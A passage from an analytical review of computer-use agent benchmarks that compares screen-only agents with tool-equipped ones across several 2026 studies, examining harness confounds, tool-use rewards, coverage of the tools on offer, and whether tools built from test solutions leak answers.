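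Studies from 2026 that ran newer models in both settings found mostly small gains. Shi, Wang and colleagues compared a screen-only agent with one that also had a command-line tool, on 244 OSWorld tasks and with a budget of 60 steps. In Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, the scores were:

| Model | GUI-only | With command-line tool | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% | 1.2 |
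| Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7% | 59.0% | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.7% | 54.5% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.7% | 24.6% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on mixed clicking and commands | 23.4% | 40.2% | 16.8 |

Stronger agents again gained little, but so did the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, even though it failed more than three quarters of the tasks when it worked by clicking. It resembles Qwen2.5-VL in the older study. On a separate benchmark that Shi and colleagues built, Qwen3.5-9B never used the commands available to it.

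Training made a much larger difference. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 4,923 successful runs in which another model had mixed clicks and commands. This barely changed its GUI-only score but raised its score with commands by more than 15 points. Much of the improvement seems to depend on knowing the particular applications, since a version trained only on applications outside OSWorld reached 27.4% with commands. The 16.8-point gain was therefore measured on a model that had practised with these tools in these applications, and is weak evidence of what an untrained model would gain.

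A small overall gain can also hide gains and losses in individual applications. With commands, GPT-5.5 completed four more tasks in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program and three more in Chrome, but three fewer in GIMP. The overall gain was three tasks out of 244.

This experiment's 244 tasks exclude those about the operating system and those that span several applications, and commands might have helped more on some of these. The agents with commands were also told the location of the task's input file, while the GUI-only agents were not, so some of the gain may come from that hint.

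Shi and colleagues tested a sixth model, EvoCUA-8B, and report that its success rose from 40.6% to 43.3% with commands, but their scores for individual applications contradict this. EvoCUA-8B did worse with commands in six of the eight applications, and the eight scores together imply an overall result of about 33.6%, so the reported gain may well have been a loss of 7 points. For the four models in the table without the special training, the application scores agree with the totals. For the trained model, they imply about 38.1% with commands, slightly below the reported 40.2%.

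Fan and colleagues also found that tools don't always help an agent that does poorly without them. They ran two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, five times each on 309 OSWorld-MCP tasks. With tools, the success rate of the version that writes out its reasoning rose from 30.5% to 34.5%, while that of the version without written reasoning fell from 25.4% to 19.5%.

Offering tools raised the reasoning version's score by 4 points, but not all of that gain came from using them. Its scores for individual applications correspond to 62 more successes over the five runs. Of these, 28 were in GIMP, Thunderbird, VLC and Chrome, where it never called a tool. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to chance and to the different wording of the prompt, which has to describe the tools. The other 34 successes account for about 2.2 of the 4 points. Even those include tasks on which the model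 called no tool, so the effect of using tools could be considerably smaller than 4 points.

### When tools come first

By late 2026, some researchers had begun to treat the screen as optional. In *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 could run code, use the accessibility tree and operate the screen with mouse and keyboard. The accessibility tools let the model press a button by referring to its entry in the tree, without having to find it in a screenshot.

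With all three, the agent scored 65.59% on 360 OSWorld tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed screenshots, mouse and keyboard, it scored 66.08%. That difference is within the normal variation between runs, but the agent needed about 12% more steps. When they removed the accessibility tools instead, the score fell to 62.79%.

This result is very different from MCPWorld's, where removing the screen and the shell lowered the agent's success rate by more than 20 points relative to the hybrid setting. The tools-only agent there was limited to the functions that each application's tools included. GPT-5.4 could not see the interface, but it could still write its own code and operate buttons and menus through the accessibility tree.

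Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 with the screen alone, so their experiment can't show how much the tools added. On the harder OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Claude Opus 5 fully solved 35.19% with their tools, compared with 31.43% for its official leaderboard entry, which they class as an ordinary computer-use loop. The 3.8-point gain is similar to that of other strong agents, but the two runs used different harnesses, which could account for some or all of the difference.

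## Can offering tools lower an agent's success?

Offering tools can lower an agent's success. Fan and colleagues found that the version of Qwen3-VL-8B without written reasoning scored 5.9 points lower with tools than without them, using the same harness. Hu and colleagues report larger losses in their May 2026 paper on ToolCUA, an agent they trained to combine clicking with tool calls. All five existing models they tested scored lower with tools, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 61.9% to 48.4%. However, the three largest losses come from comparisons between different harnesses, so it is unclear how much of each drop the tools caused.

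### Five losses and one gain

Hu and colleagues used the tasks and tools of OSWorld-MCP, with a limit of 50 steps. They left out the deliberately impossible tasks, which reduced the set from 361 to 333.

| Model | GUI-only | With tools | Change in points | Average steps, GUI-only | Average steps, with tools | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.0% | 28.2% | −0.8 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 0.003 |
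| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.1% | 38.1% | −3.0 | 25.9 | 17.4 | 6.10 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 52.6% | 40.5% | −12.1 | 25.0 | 26.1 | 7.49 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.7% | 43.5% | −4.2 | 23.6 | 19.2 | 4.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 48.4% | −13.5 | 23.3 | 19.1 | 3.9 |
| ToolCUA-8B | 42.9% | 46.8% | +3.9 | 19.4 | 14.9 | 0.74 |

The paper's appendix describes the last column as an average over successful runs on tasks where tools help. But the paper also breaks the calls down by outcome for Claude 4 Sonnet and ToolCUA, and that breakdown matches the column only if the average covers all 333 tasks.

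The paper attributes the losses to two opposite mistakes. Some models underuse tools and keep clicking when a tool call would be shorter. Qwen3-VL-8B made about one tool call across all 333 tasks. That explains why it gained nothing, but not why it lost 0.8 points, because almost all its actions were ones it could also take without tools. The loss amounts to fewer than three tasks and may be due to chance.

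Other models overuse tools. Qwen3-VL-235B made about six calls per task and finished in far fewer steps, yet it completed fewer tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that such a model stops looking at the screen too early, calls a tool before it has the information it needs, or commits to a shorter but less reliable route. This is consistent with the earlier break-even calculation, in which a call helps only if it is more reliable than the whole series of clicks it replaces.

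Claude 4 Sonnet often called tools even on tasks that weren't marked as helped by them. On those 95 tasks, it averaged 2.9 calls when it succeeded and 3.8 when it failed, compared with 4.3 and 5.4 on the 238 tasks marked as helped. This may not be overuse, because failed runs are usually longer, which leaves room for more calls, and a call on an unmarked task may only read a file. EvoCUA-32B is a stronger candidate for overuse. It averaged 7.5 calls per task, but the paper's figures imply that only about 32 of its 135 successes included a call, so most of its calls were probably in failed runs. The paper infers overuse from averages like these and doesn't count how many runs went wrong at a tool call.

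### Where the GUI-only scores came from

Hu and colleagues ran the two Qwen models in both settings. For EvoCUA-32B and the two Claude models, they ran only the hybrid setting, in OSWorld-MCP's harness, and took the GUI-only scores from official OSWorld runs. Xie and colleagues usually produce official results by running agent code that the developer supplies, so the prompts and screenshot handling can differ from those in OSWorld-MCP. For these three models, both the tools and the harness changed between settings.

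A detail of the harness can affect the score as much as the tools do. When Fan and colleagues showed their reasoning model only the last two screenshots instead of the last four, its score with tools fell from 34.5% to 30.6%, a loss almost exactly as large as its gain from tools.

Claude 4 Sonnet is a useful test case because Jia and colleagues had already run it in both settings with one harness:

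| Comparison | Tasks | GUI-only | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harness, preprint of OSWorld-MCP | 361 | 40.1% | 43.3% | +3.2 |
| One harness, final version of OSWorld-MCP | 361 | 38.9% | 45.0% | +6.1 |
| Two harnesses, ToolCUA paper | 333 | 47.7% | 43.5% | −4.2 |

The three scores with tools are within 1.7 points of one another, which is unsurprising because the ToolCUA paper follows OSWorld-MCP's prompts and the two papers share several authors. The GUI-only scores differ by up to 8.8 points, so whether tools seem to help depends on which one is the baseline. If the ToolCUA paper had used the 38.9% that Jia and colleagues now report, it would have shown a gain of 4.6 points with tools instead of a loss of 4.2.

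The different task sets may explain much of the higher baseline. Yutori's copy of the official results lists one 50-step run of Claude 4 Sonnet, at 43.9%. If this is the run in question and it covered 361 tasks, the agent completed about 158. The ToolCUA paper's 47.7% of 333 tasks is about 159. So leaving out 28 tasks on which the agent scored zero could alone have raised the baseline from 43.9% to 47.7%.

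Claude seems to have done much better on the impossible tasks with tools. The revised score of 45.0% in Jia and colleagues' code repository corresponds to about 162 of 361 tasks, and the ToolCUA paper's 43.5% corresponds to about 145 of 333. If the two sets of runs were alike, about 17 of the successes were on impossible tasks. Over all 361 tasks, the scores would then be 43.9% for the official GUI-only run and 45.0% for the revised result with tools, a gain of 1.1 points. This reconstruction uses rounded scores and appears in neither paper, but it suggests that the choice of tasks alone could reverse the result.

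The 1.1-point difference is no better an estimate of the tools' effect, because the harnesses still differ. The official score also comes from a single run, and the model scores 41.4% with 100 steps on the same list, so a few points could easily be chance. The model's settings may also differ. The example command in the OSWorld-MCP repository calls a "thinking" variant of Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes out its reasoning first, but the official entry doesn't mention that variant.

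The 6.1-point gain is the best of these estimates because both scores come from the same harness. But Claude's GUI-only score in that harness is about five points lower than its official one, so some of the gain may be due to a poor fit between model and harness.

The ToolCUA paper has no GUI-only score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or EvoCUA-32B in OSWorld-MCP's harness, so they can't be checked this way. Their drops of 12 to 14 points are large enough that tools may well have caused some of the loss. EvoCUA-8B, a smaller model from the same family, probably also did worse when Shi and colleagues gave it a command-line tool. The most credible of the five losses is Qwen3-VL-235B's, because the same team ran it in both settings. But that loss amounts to only ten tasks, and the two settings used prompts from different sources.

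### How a reward for apt tool use changed behaviour

Hu and colleagues built ToolCUA from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that almost never called a tool. Recorded runs that mix clicks and tool calls are scarce, so they made artificial ones from 10,000 recordings of tasks done entirely through the screen. Other AI models invented 4,350 tools that could have done parts of the recorded tasks. They then replaced stretches of clicking with calls to these tools and wrote the results the calls would have returned. Qwen3-VL-8B learned from these artificial runs and then practised on about 5,000 steps at which a run switches between clicking and tools. This raised its success with tools from 28.2% to 38.1%.

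In the last stage, the model worked on virtual machines with real tools and made 32 attempts at each task. Each attempt earned a reward:

R = R_format + R_success + 0.4 × R_tool + 0.2 × R_length

The first two terms reward a correctly formatted answer and a completed task. R_tool is 1 if the agent completes the task and follows the task's label, calling at least one tool where tools help and none where they don't, and 0 otherwise. To produce the labels, a strong model attempted each task repeatedly with and without tools, and human reviewers checked the outcome. In a sample of 100 tasks, people agreed with 91.7% of the labels that favoured tools and 80% of those that didn't.

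R_length compares the number of steps *s* in a successful attempt with the average length *m* of the attempts at the same task. It is 1 + (*m* − *s*)/*m* if the attempt is shorter than average and exp(−(*s* − *m*)/(30 − *m*)) if it is longer, where 30 is the step budget in training. R_length is zero for failed attempts.

Suppose the attempts at a task average 15 steps. The length term is 1.33 for a successful attempt of 10 steps and 0.63 for one of 22 steps. After weighting, the shorter attempt earns about 0.14 more. Following the label earns 0.40 more, and on a task where tools help, a single tool call is enough to earn it. The reward therefore puts more weight on whether the agent uses tools than on how many steps the tools save.

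R_tool averaged over tasks is the same measure as the Tool Invocation Rate described earlier, with different labels. ToolCUA's rate rose from 8.4% to 24.3%, which is partly a sign that training improved what it rewarded.

Both the reward and the artificial runs seem to have been necessary. Without the reward's tool and length terms, success was about 7 points lower after 20 training steps, and tool use went up and down without a trend. With those terms but without the artificial runs, the model continued to make almost no calls, probably because a reward for successful tool use can't reinforce something the model never tries.

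After training, ToolCUA made few tool calls, nearly all of them in runs that succeeded. On the 238 tasks marked as ones where tools should help, it averaged 2.11 calls in successful runs and 0.12 in failed ones. On the unmarked tasks it made almost none. Hu and colleagues regard this as selective use, but it also looks like underuse. By their figures, the agent completed 109 of the marked tasks and called a tool on only 36 of those. The failed runs contain about 15 calls in total, so the agent called a tool on at most 22% of the marked tasks.

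An agent that recognised which tasks suit tools would presumably also call them on many tasks it then fails. ToolCUA may instead have learned when calls work on particular tasks. Of the 339 tasks in its last stage of training, 141 came directly from OSWorld, which also supplies the test tasks, and 124 were reworded or altered versions of existing tasks. But memory can't explain all of the improvement, because success also rose from 9.8% to 23.9% on tasks that involve several applications, which that stage left out.

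ToolCUA kept most of its improvement when tested without tools. Using only the screen, it completed 42.9% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model it started from. Another copy of that model, trained only on clicking with a similar amount of data, reached 42.05%, so training on both clicking and tool calls gave little advantage when the agent had only the screen. Offering tools during the test added 3.9 points, or 13 tasks. This gain is more credible than the Claude models' losses because the same team ran the tests with and without tools.

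### One harness, two versions of a model

Fan and colleagues tested the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL-8B in the same harness, which avoided the problem of different harnesses. The harness searches 120 tools for those that match the task and the application in use, and shows the model up to 18. Both versions had 50 steps per task and attempted the 309 tasks five times in each setting.

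| | Reasoning version | Non-reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-only success | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Success with tools | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Change in points | +4.0 | −5.9 |
| Tasks on which it called a tool | 55 (17.8%) | 32 (10.4%) |
| Share of the 230 tasks with a relevant tool | 23.9% | 13.9% |
| Tasks it wrongly declared finished | 67 | 102 |

Both changes are more than twice their standard error, which estimates how much an average would vary across repeated runs. The same tools and harness thus helped one model and hurt another. Both models left most of the tools unused. In the VLC media player, 16 of 17 tasks had a relevant tool, but neither version called one.

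The version whose score fell also used tools less, so the kind of overuse described in the ToolCUA paper is an unlikely explanation. Fan and colleagues attribute the loss to how it handled tools. It never used the spreadsheet tools, invented 97 tool names, and often stopped because it wrongly judged the task finished. The invented names all occurred in two tasks, which could account for at most 0.6 points. The premature endings could account for much more, but Fan and colleagues count them only in the runs with tools, so the counts don't show whether offering tools made them more common.

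The two versions differ in more than their written reasoning, so comparing them doesn't show that the reasoning makes tools useful. The paper treats the link as an association for this reason. A better test would switch written reasoning on and off within one model.

### Changes without a single tool call

Tools can affect an agent even if it never uses them. In the hybrid setting, the prompt at every step includes tool descriptions and instructions for calling them. A difference between the two settings therefore combines the effects of the tool calls, the altered prompt, and chance.

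We can estimate from Fan and colleagues' results how much of each change occurred where the agent made no tool calls. They publish a success rate for each application but not all of the task counts, so the counts below are inferred. The inferred counts reproduce all four overall success rates and match the counts the paper does state, which are 17 tasks for VLC and 89 for Chrome and the multi-application tasks combined.

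The changes in the table are recalculated from these counts and do not appear in the paper. For example, GIMP has 26 tasks, which makes 130 attempts over five runs. The non-reasoning version's success rate fell from 57.7% without tools to 34.6% with them, or from 75 successes to 45, a loss of 30. Three of the changes are not whole numbers, perhaps because some tasks give partial credit.

| Application | Tasks | Reasoning version: share of tasks with a call | Reasoning version: change in successes | Non-reasoning version: share of tasks with a call | Non-reasoning version: change in successes |
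|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice spreadsheets | 47 | 21% | +1 | 0% | −23 |
| LibreOffice documents | 23 | 52% | −7 | 22% | −17.4 |
| LibreOffice slides | 47 | 40% | −4 | 40% | −7.5 |
| VS Code | 21 | 14% | +12 | 19% | −12 |
| Operating system | 24 | 8% | +7 | 4% | +4 |
| Several applications | 75 | 11% | +25 | 4% | +10.8 |
| GIMP | 26 | 0% | +9 | 0% | −30 |
| Thunderbird | 15 | 0% | +3 | 0% | −2 |
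| VLC | 17 | 0% | +13 | 0% | −9 |
| Chrome | 14 | 0% | +3 | 0% | −6 |
| All | 309 | 17.8% | +62 | 10.4% | −92.1 |

Neither version called a tool in GIMP, Thunderbird, VLC or Chrome. These four applications account for 28 (9 + 3 + 13 + 3) of the reasoning version's 62 additional successes, or 45%, which is 1.8 of the 4.0 percentage points it gained. They also account for 47 (30 + 2 + 9 + 6) of the non-reasoning version's 92 lost successes, or 51%, which is 3.0 of the 5.9 percentage points it lost.

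The non-reasoning version also never called a tool in the spreadsheet program, where it lost another 23 successes. In total, 70 of its 92 lost successes (76%) were in applications where it made no calls. Tool calls can account for a loss of about 1.4 points, plus any losses they caused that were offset by gains elsewhere in the same applications. The 5.9-point fall is good evidence that offering tools can hurt a model, but weak evidence that using them does.

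The other 34 successes the reasoning version gained may not all come from tool calls. In VS Code, it called a tool on 14% of the tasks (three of 21), so at most about 15 of its 105 attempts could have included a call. It gained 12 successes there, so calls could explain the whole gain only if they turned at least 12 of those attempts from failures into successes. In documents and slides, where it called tools most often, it did slightly worse than it did without them.

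Chance could explain the changes in applications where the agent made no tool calls, but some of them look too consistent for that. Fan and colleagues also ran the hybrid setting with three other rules for keeping screenshots. In GIMP, the non-reasoning version's success was 38.5%, 50.8% and 46.9% in those runs, compared with 57.7% without tools. In VLC, the reasoning version's success was above its GUI-only level under all three rules. This suggests that the altered prompt does affect the agent, though perhaps fairly arbitrarily. A change of 23 points in GIMP is only about six tasks, and a different wording might have changed the results of other tasks in the opposite direction.

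An experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also shows how much the order of the tool list might matter. In their preprint, Jia and colleagues normally listed the tools for the current application alphabetically. When they shuffled the same tools, success at 15 steps rose from 20.5% to 22.7%. All of the increase came from the 111 tasks on which no tool was supposed to save work, where success rose from 9.9% to 18.0%. On the other tasks, where a tool was supposed to save work, success fell from 24.9% to 24.7%.

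When the model was given all 158 tools instead, its success fell to 15.5%. The fall came entirely from the marked tasks, and the model completed fewer of these with the help of a tool. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the length of the tool descriptions, which seemed to make the model less likely to call tools. But 15.5% is still about twice its GUI-only score of 7.4%, so the model did better with all the tools than with none. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the normal setting scores 17.4% in the revised results, only 1.9 points above the score with all the tools.

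None of these experiments includes a run in which the agent reads the tool descriptions but cannot call the tools. Such a run would separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of the calls much more directly than a breakdown by application does.

### Comparing runs with and without calls

Comparing runs in which an agent called a tool with runs in which it didn't doesn't isolate the effect of using tools, because the model chooses when to call one. In Fan and colleagues' comparison for LibreOffice's document program, the reasoning version succeeded on 42% of the tasks with a tool call and 82% of those without. If the model called tools mainly on harder tasks, the tasks with calls would have a lower success rate even if every call helped. Fan and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the gap, along with calls that passed the wrong values to complicated tools.

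The two percentages are also hard to reconcile with the model's other results. The model called a tool on about half of the document tasks, so the percentages imply an overall success rate of about 61%, but the published rate is 45.2%. The percentages and the published rate may come from different runs.

A fairer comparison holds difficulty constant by comparing attempts at the same task with and without a tool call. When Fan and colleagues did this in their training experiments, attempts with a tool call succeeded 3.1 points less often, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model still chose when to call a tool within each task, but the result gives no sign that its calls were very useful or very harmful.

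### More calls without more successes

If underuse were the main problem, an agent that called tools more often should succeed more often. Fan and colleagues tested this by training the reasoning version with a bonus for tool calls. The agent earned the bonus the first time it made a call with a particular set of values, if the call ran without an error and did more than read information. It received the bonus even if it then failed the task. At the steps where the bonus applied, it was larger than the reward for completing the task.

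Within 23 training steps on a set of 24 tasks, the agent's rate of tool use in spreadsheet work rose from 3% to 33%. The 3% is much lower than the 21% in the table above, so the two figures evidently come from different measures of use or different tasks. The increase remained when the model always chose its most likely action, so the random variation used in training didn't cause it.

The extra tool calls did not lead to more successes. Of 48 tasks kept out of training, none changed lastingly from failure to success, and on the seven that involved spreadsheet tools, success stayed at its original level. Two other methods, training the model to imitate its better attempts and adding tool documentation to the prompt, also increased tool calls but not successes.

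Fan and colleagues conclude that the model could learn to call tools more often but not to call them well. The find-and-replace and file-conversion calls described earlier support this, because they ran without errors but never had the intended effect. The evidence is limited, since each version was trained only once and a test of seven spreadsheet tasks could easily miss a modest improvement. But it does show that a higher rate of tool use doesn't by itself mean a better agent.

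ToolCUA's training had a different result, possibly because it rewarded tool use only when the agent completed the task. It also began with thousands of examples of tool calls in context, which Fan and colleagues did not provide. They propose training on checked examples from stronger models as the next step. The two projects also differ in model version, tasks and amount of training, so comparing them cannot show which differences mattered.

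## How much depends on which tools are supplied?

The choice of tools can change an agent's success rate by more than 20 percentage points, even if the model and the tasks stay the same. Zhou and colleagues compared screen-only agents with command-only agents. Their best command agent passed 48.2% of the tasks with the commands they first supplied, and 69.3% after they had those commands repaired. Their best screen agent passed 59.1%, so repairing the commands changed which type of agent scored higher.

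### One set of tasks, two interfaces

Most of the tasks come from *OpenComputer* (2026), a collection of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications with scripts that check the final state. Zhou and colleagues kept the applications for which *CLI-Anything* (2026) supplies commands. CLI-Anything turns a graphical application into a command-line program. For each application, it produces a separate Python package of commands, along with written instructions, called skills, for agents using the commands.

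The final set has 440 tasks in 18 applications, including the audio editor Audacity, the reference manager Zotero and the video-call program Zoom. The original instructions explained which menus to use, so Zhou and colleagues rewrote them to describe only the desired result. They removed tasks that made sense in only one interface, added others to restore the balance, and inspected the tasks by hand. They then tested screen agents and command agents with identical instructions, starting states and checkers.

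The wording of a task sometimes favors one kind of agent over another. One Zoom task asks for a blurred background but also names the configuration file and the keys to change, which is of little use to an agent that has to find the setting in a menu.

The command agents could use a shell to find and run the supplied commands and to read files. If no command could do the job, they were supposed to declare the task impossible. Zhou and colleagues used the prompt to ban direct edits but describe no technical barrier, so an agent could have made them through the shell.

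### The same models in both settings

The best screen agent used GPT-5.4 and the best command agent used GPT-5.5, which ran only with commands. The 10.9-point difference between them therefore compares two models as well as two interfaces. Three models ran in both settings:

| Model | Screen only | Original commands only | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | −34.8 |
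| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | −31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | −23.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | not run | 48.2% | |

The command agents and screen agents also ran in different harnesses. The command agents ran in Codex and Claude Code, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding agents, while the screen agents ran in a loop of screenshots and mouse or keyboard actions. Some of the 24 to 35 points may come from the change in harness. The comparison also replaces the screen with tools, so it doesn't measure what these models would have gained from having both.

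With the same commands in the same harness, GPT-5.5 passed 212 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 107. GPT-5.5 therefore passed at least 105 of the 333 tasks that GPT-5.4 failed, using the tools supplied. The gap was widest in spreadsheets, where GPT-5.4 passed none of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 47.2%. GPT-5.5 may have been better at finding and combining commands, or less likely to declare a task impossible. It may also have followed the ban on direct edits less strictly. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

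### Gaps in the commands

Zhou and colleagues read 80 randomly chosen failures of the GPT-5.5 command agent and 80 of the GPT-5.4 screen agent, and assigned each failure one main cause. They attributed 75 of the 80 command failures (93.8%) to gaps in the skills. Either the necessary command did not exist, or it did not work as documented. This group also includes cases like the Audacity preference described earlier, where the agent could not use the commands to find out how the application stores a setting.

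Another Audacity task shows such a gap, because every screen agent passed it and every command agent failed. The task is to add four chapter labels, such as "Intro" and "Chapter 1", on a new label track in an audiobook project. A screen agent can create the track from a menu and type the titles. The supplied commands did not reliably write the track and its labels into the project file, and failed runs often left the project unchanged.

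The screen agents failed differently. In 61.3% of the sample, the agent made a mistake while carrying out a sequence of steps, such as skipping a confirmation. In the other 38.7%, it did not find the right menu or control.

Zhou and colleagues also measured tool coverage, the share of the tasks' requirements that the supplied tools can meet. They divided the checkers into checkpoints, such as whether an object has the right label, and compared the code of each checkpoint with the code of the commands. A checkpoint counted as covered only if a command could reliably produce the state that the checker reads. The original commands covered 37.6% of the checkpoints.

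Commands covered only 37.6% of checkpoints, yet the best command agent passed 48.2% of the tasks, even though a task passes only if all its checks do. Success can exceed coverage because coverage counts checkpoints, not tasks, and a covered checkpoint may matter in many more tasks than an uncovered one. A checkpoint also counted as uncovered if its command handled only some cases, even if the command was good enough for a particular task.

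### Repairs made with the checkers in hand

Zhou and colleagues then used GPT-5.5, the model in their best command agent, to repair the gaps. It compared the checkers with the commands, added or fixed whatever was missing, tested each command's output with the real checkers, and updated the documentation that agents read. People inspected and approved each phase. Coverage rose to 100% of the checkpoints, and the agent passed 93 more tasks than before.

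The table gives the number of tasks passed for each kind of work, recalculated from the published percentages. The counts add up to the published totals.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge management | 49 | 21 | 11 | 40 |
| Audio | 49 | 36 | 21 | 40 |
| Graphics debugging | 41 | 21 | 4 | 20 |
| Video and streaming | 38 | 23 | 23 | 33 |
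| Communication | 20 | 14 | 10 | 19 |
| Visual design | 51 | 24 | 28 | 34 |
| Presentations | 32 | 25 | 15 | 21 |
| CAD and 3D | 49 | 23 | 33 | 36 |
| Game development | 19 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| Web | 17 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Spreadsheets | 36 | 22 | 17 | 15 |
| Documents | 39 | 20 | 25 | 22 |
| All | 440 | 260 | 212 | 305 |

Knowledge management, audio and graphics debugging account for 64 of the 93 additional successes. The losses in spreadsheets and documents total five tasks and may be due to chance.

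Zhou and colleagues call the 69.3% a diagnostic upper bound and not a fair baseline, because the repairs used information that a tool developer wouldn't normally have. Someone who writes commands for Audacity can guess what users want, but doesn't know which property of the project file a test will inspect. The model that made the repairs could read the test, so it could add missing functions and also make existing ones save their results in the exact form the checker expected. The 69.3% therefore estimates how this agent would do if its commands had no gaps on these particular checks, and doesn't predict how the repaired commands would do on other tasks.

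The figure is an upper bound only in this loose sense, since a stronger model or better-designed commands could well produce a higher score. Comparing it with the screen agent's 59.1% also doesn't show that commands are better, because the screen agent got no comparable help.

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues gave the screen agent more detailed instructions for 176 tasks, spelling out the menu paths, the dialogs and the order of the steps. GPT-5.4's success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task, although its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. Such instructions describe how to use existing controls, while a repaired command can let an agent do something it couldn't do before.

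The GPT-5.5 agent originally failed 228 tasks. If the sample is representative, gaps in the skills were the main cause of 93.8% of those failures, or about 214. Closing every identified gap produced a net gain of only 93 tasks, so in more than half of those 214 cases the agent apparently still failed once suitable commands existed. The repair tests show that the commands can produce each required state, but the agent still has to choose the right ones and combine them over a whole task. In Chrome, the agent passed six of 17 tasks both before and after the repairs, while the screen agent passed 15.

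### Where OSWorld-MCP's tools came from

The tools in OSWorld-MCP were closer to the test from the start. An AI model attempted OSWorld's tasks by writing code, and Jia and colleagues turned 72 of the working solutions into tools. They added 192 tools from existing MCP servers, for a total of 264. Reviewers then checked whether each tool worked, was useful in practice and could serve more than one purpose, and kept 158. According to the project's code repository, 25 of the 158 are distractors, included to test how well agents cope with tools they don't need.

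The 250 tasks the reviewers marked make up 69% of the benchmark. Fan and colleagues, with 120 tools, found a relevant tool for 74% of their tasks. Neither figure is comparable with the 37.6% reported by Zhou and colleagues, who counted checkpoints and required a command to produce the exact final state. A tool can be relevant to a task because it saves the agent some work, even if it can't finish the task.

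A different team could build a rather different tool set for the same benchmark. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyAct*, wrote 122 tools for OSWorld applications, including GIMP and Thunderbird, which have no tools in OSWorld-MCP:

| Application | Tools in OSWorld-MCP | Tools in AnyAct's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice spreadsheets | 30 | 32 |
| LibreOffice slides | 22 | 23 |
| LibreOffice documents | 15 | 21 |
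| VS Code | 20 | 13 |
| VLC | 12 | 11 |
| GIMP | 0 | 9 |
| Thunderbird | 0 | 13 |
| Chrome | 12 | 0 |
| Operating system | 47 | 0 |
| All | 158 | 122 |

Xu and colleagues tested their agent only on the 198 tasks in the seven applications for which they had written tools. They left out OSWorld's tasks in Chrome, in the operating system and across several applications. A tool set can therefore look more complete either because its developers added tools or because they narrowed the set of tasks.

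The number of tools is a poor measure of coverage, because tools vary widely in scope. One of the VS Code tools in AnyAct's catalogue runs terminal commands, which lets an agent do far more than a tool that only reads a spreadsheet's zoom level.

### Can a tool contain the answer?

A tool that began as a working solution to a test task may contain part of the answer. In the worst case, its code includes the file name, the cell range and the values the checker expects, and the agent only has to call it. The score would then measure whether the agent can recognize the right tool, and would give almost no evidence of whether it could do similar work on another file. Jia and colleagues anticipated this problem and report removing tools specific to one task.

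This deals with the worst case, but the choice of which functions to offer can also bring in information about the test. One of the 158 tools, `fill_blank_down`, fills empty spreadsheet cells with the value above them. It takes the columns as an input, so it would work on any spreadsheet, but it also completes most of the OSWorld task about blank cells described earlier. Another tool, `add_files_exclude`, hides files and folders in VS Code's file list, and the agent that had to hide certain folders used it to do nearly the whole task in one call. A spreadsheet program or code editor has hundreds of functions, and a tool set designed without seeing the test might have lacked these two.

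There is a reasonable case for choosing tools this way, because most OSWorld tasks come from real users' questions, and a company building tools for an agent would also begin with common requests. The measured gain is then a fair estimate for the requests the company studied, but it may be too high for later requests.

Xu and colleagues developed their tool catalogue while OSWorld's tasks were public, and they acknowledge that knowledge of the tasks may have influenced its design. Some of the tools have very specific names. `calculate_employee_ages` turns a column of birthdays into ages, and `calculate_annual_asset_changes` works out yearly changes in asset values. The second almost exactly matches an OSWorld task, which is to calculate, in a new sheet, the percentage changes in current, fixed and other assets from 2015 to 2019.

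Xu and colleagues label each tool by scope, and only eight of the 122 are "workflow" tools, which carry out a broad procedure. They point out that this label misses some tools that fit the test closely. For example, `calculate_employee_ages` is in the middle category, with 68 others, because it performs a single operation on a whole column.

When an agent succeeds with a closely fitting tool available, that tool may not be the reason. In the run that Xu and colleagues print for the asset task, the agent never called `calculate_annual_asset_changes`. It used general-purpose tools to read the spreadsheet, create a sheet, and write the headers and formulas.

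With these tools, along with a shell and the screen, their agent completed 153 of the 198 tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50 steps. The same model completed about 123 by clicking alone. Of the 30 extra successes, 11 were in spreadsheets, the application with five of the eight workflow tools. Another seven were in GIMP, where ten of the 26 tasks are deliberately impossible and the agent may only have become better at reporting that a task can't be done. The two runs also used different harnesses. Removing the specific tools and running the agent again could show how much they matter, but Xu and colleagues leave that test for later.

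The small gains of the stronger agents on OSWorld-MCP suggest that leaked answers had a limited effect. In the preprint, tools raised Claude 4 Sonnet's success on the 250 marked tasks by only 4.2 points at 50 steps. A capable model should have gained far more if many of the tools had contained complete answers, unless it rarely called them. Leaked answers are a greater concern for OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained about 18 points on those tasks.

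### What a test on unseen tasks would show

The direct way to check is to freeze the tool set and test it on new tasks in the same applications, written by people who haven't seen the list of tools. The same agent should attempt the old and new tasks, with and without the tools. The scores without tools are necessary because the new tasks may be harder.

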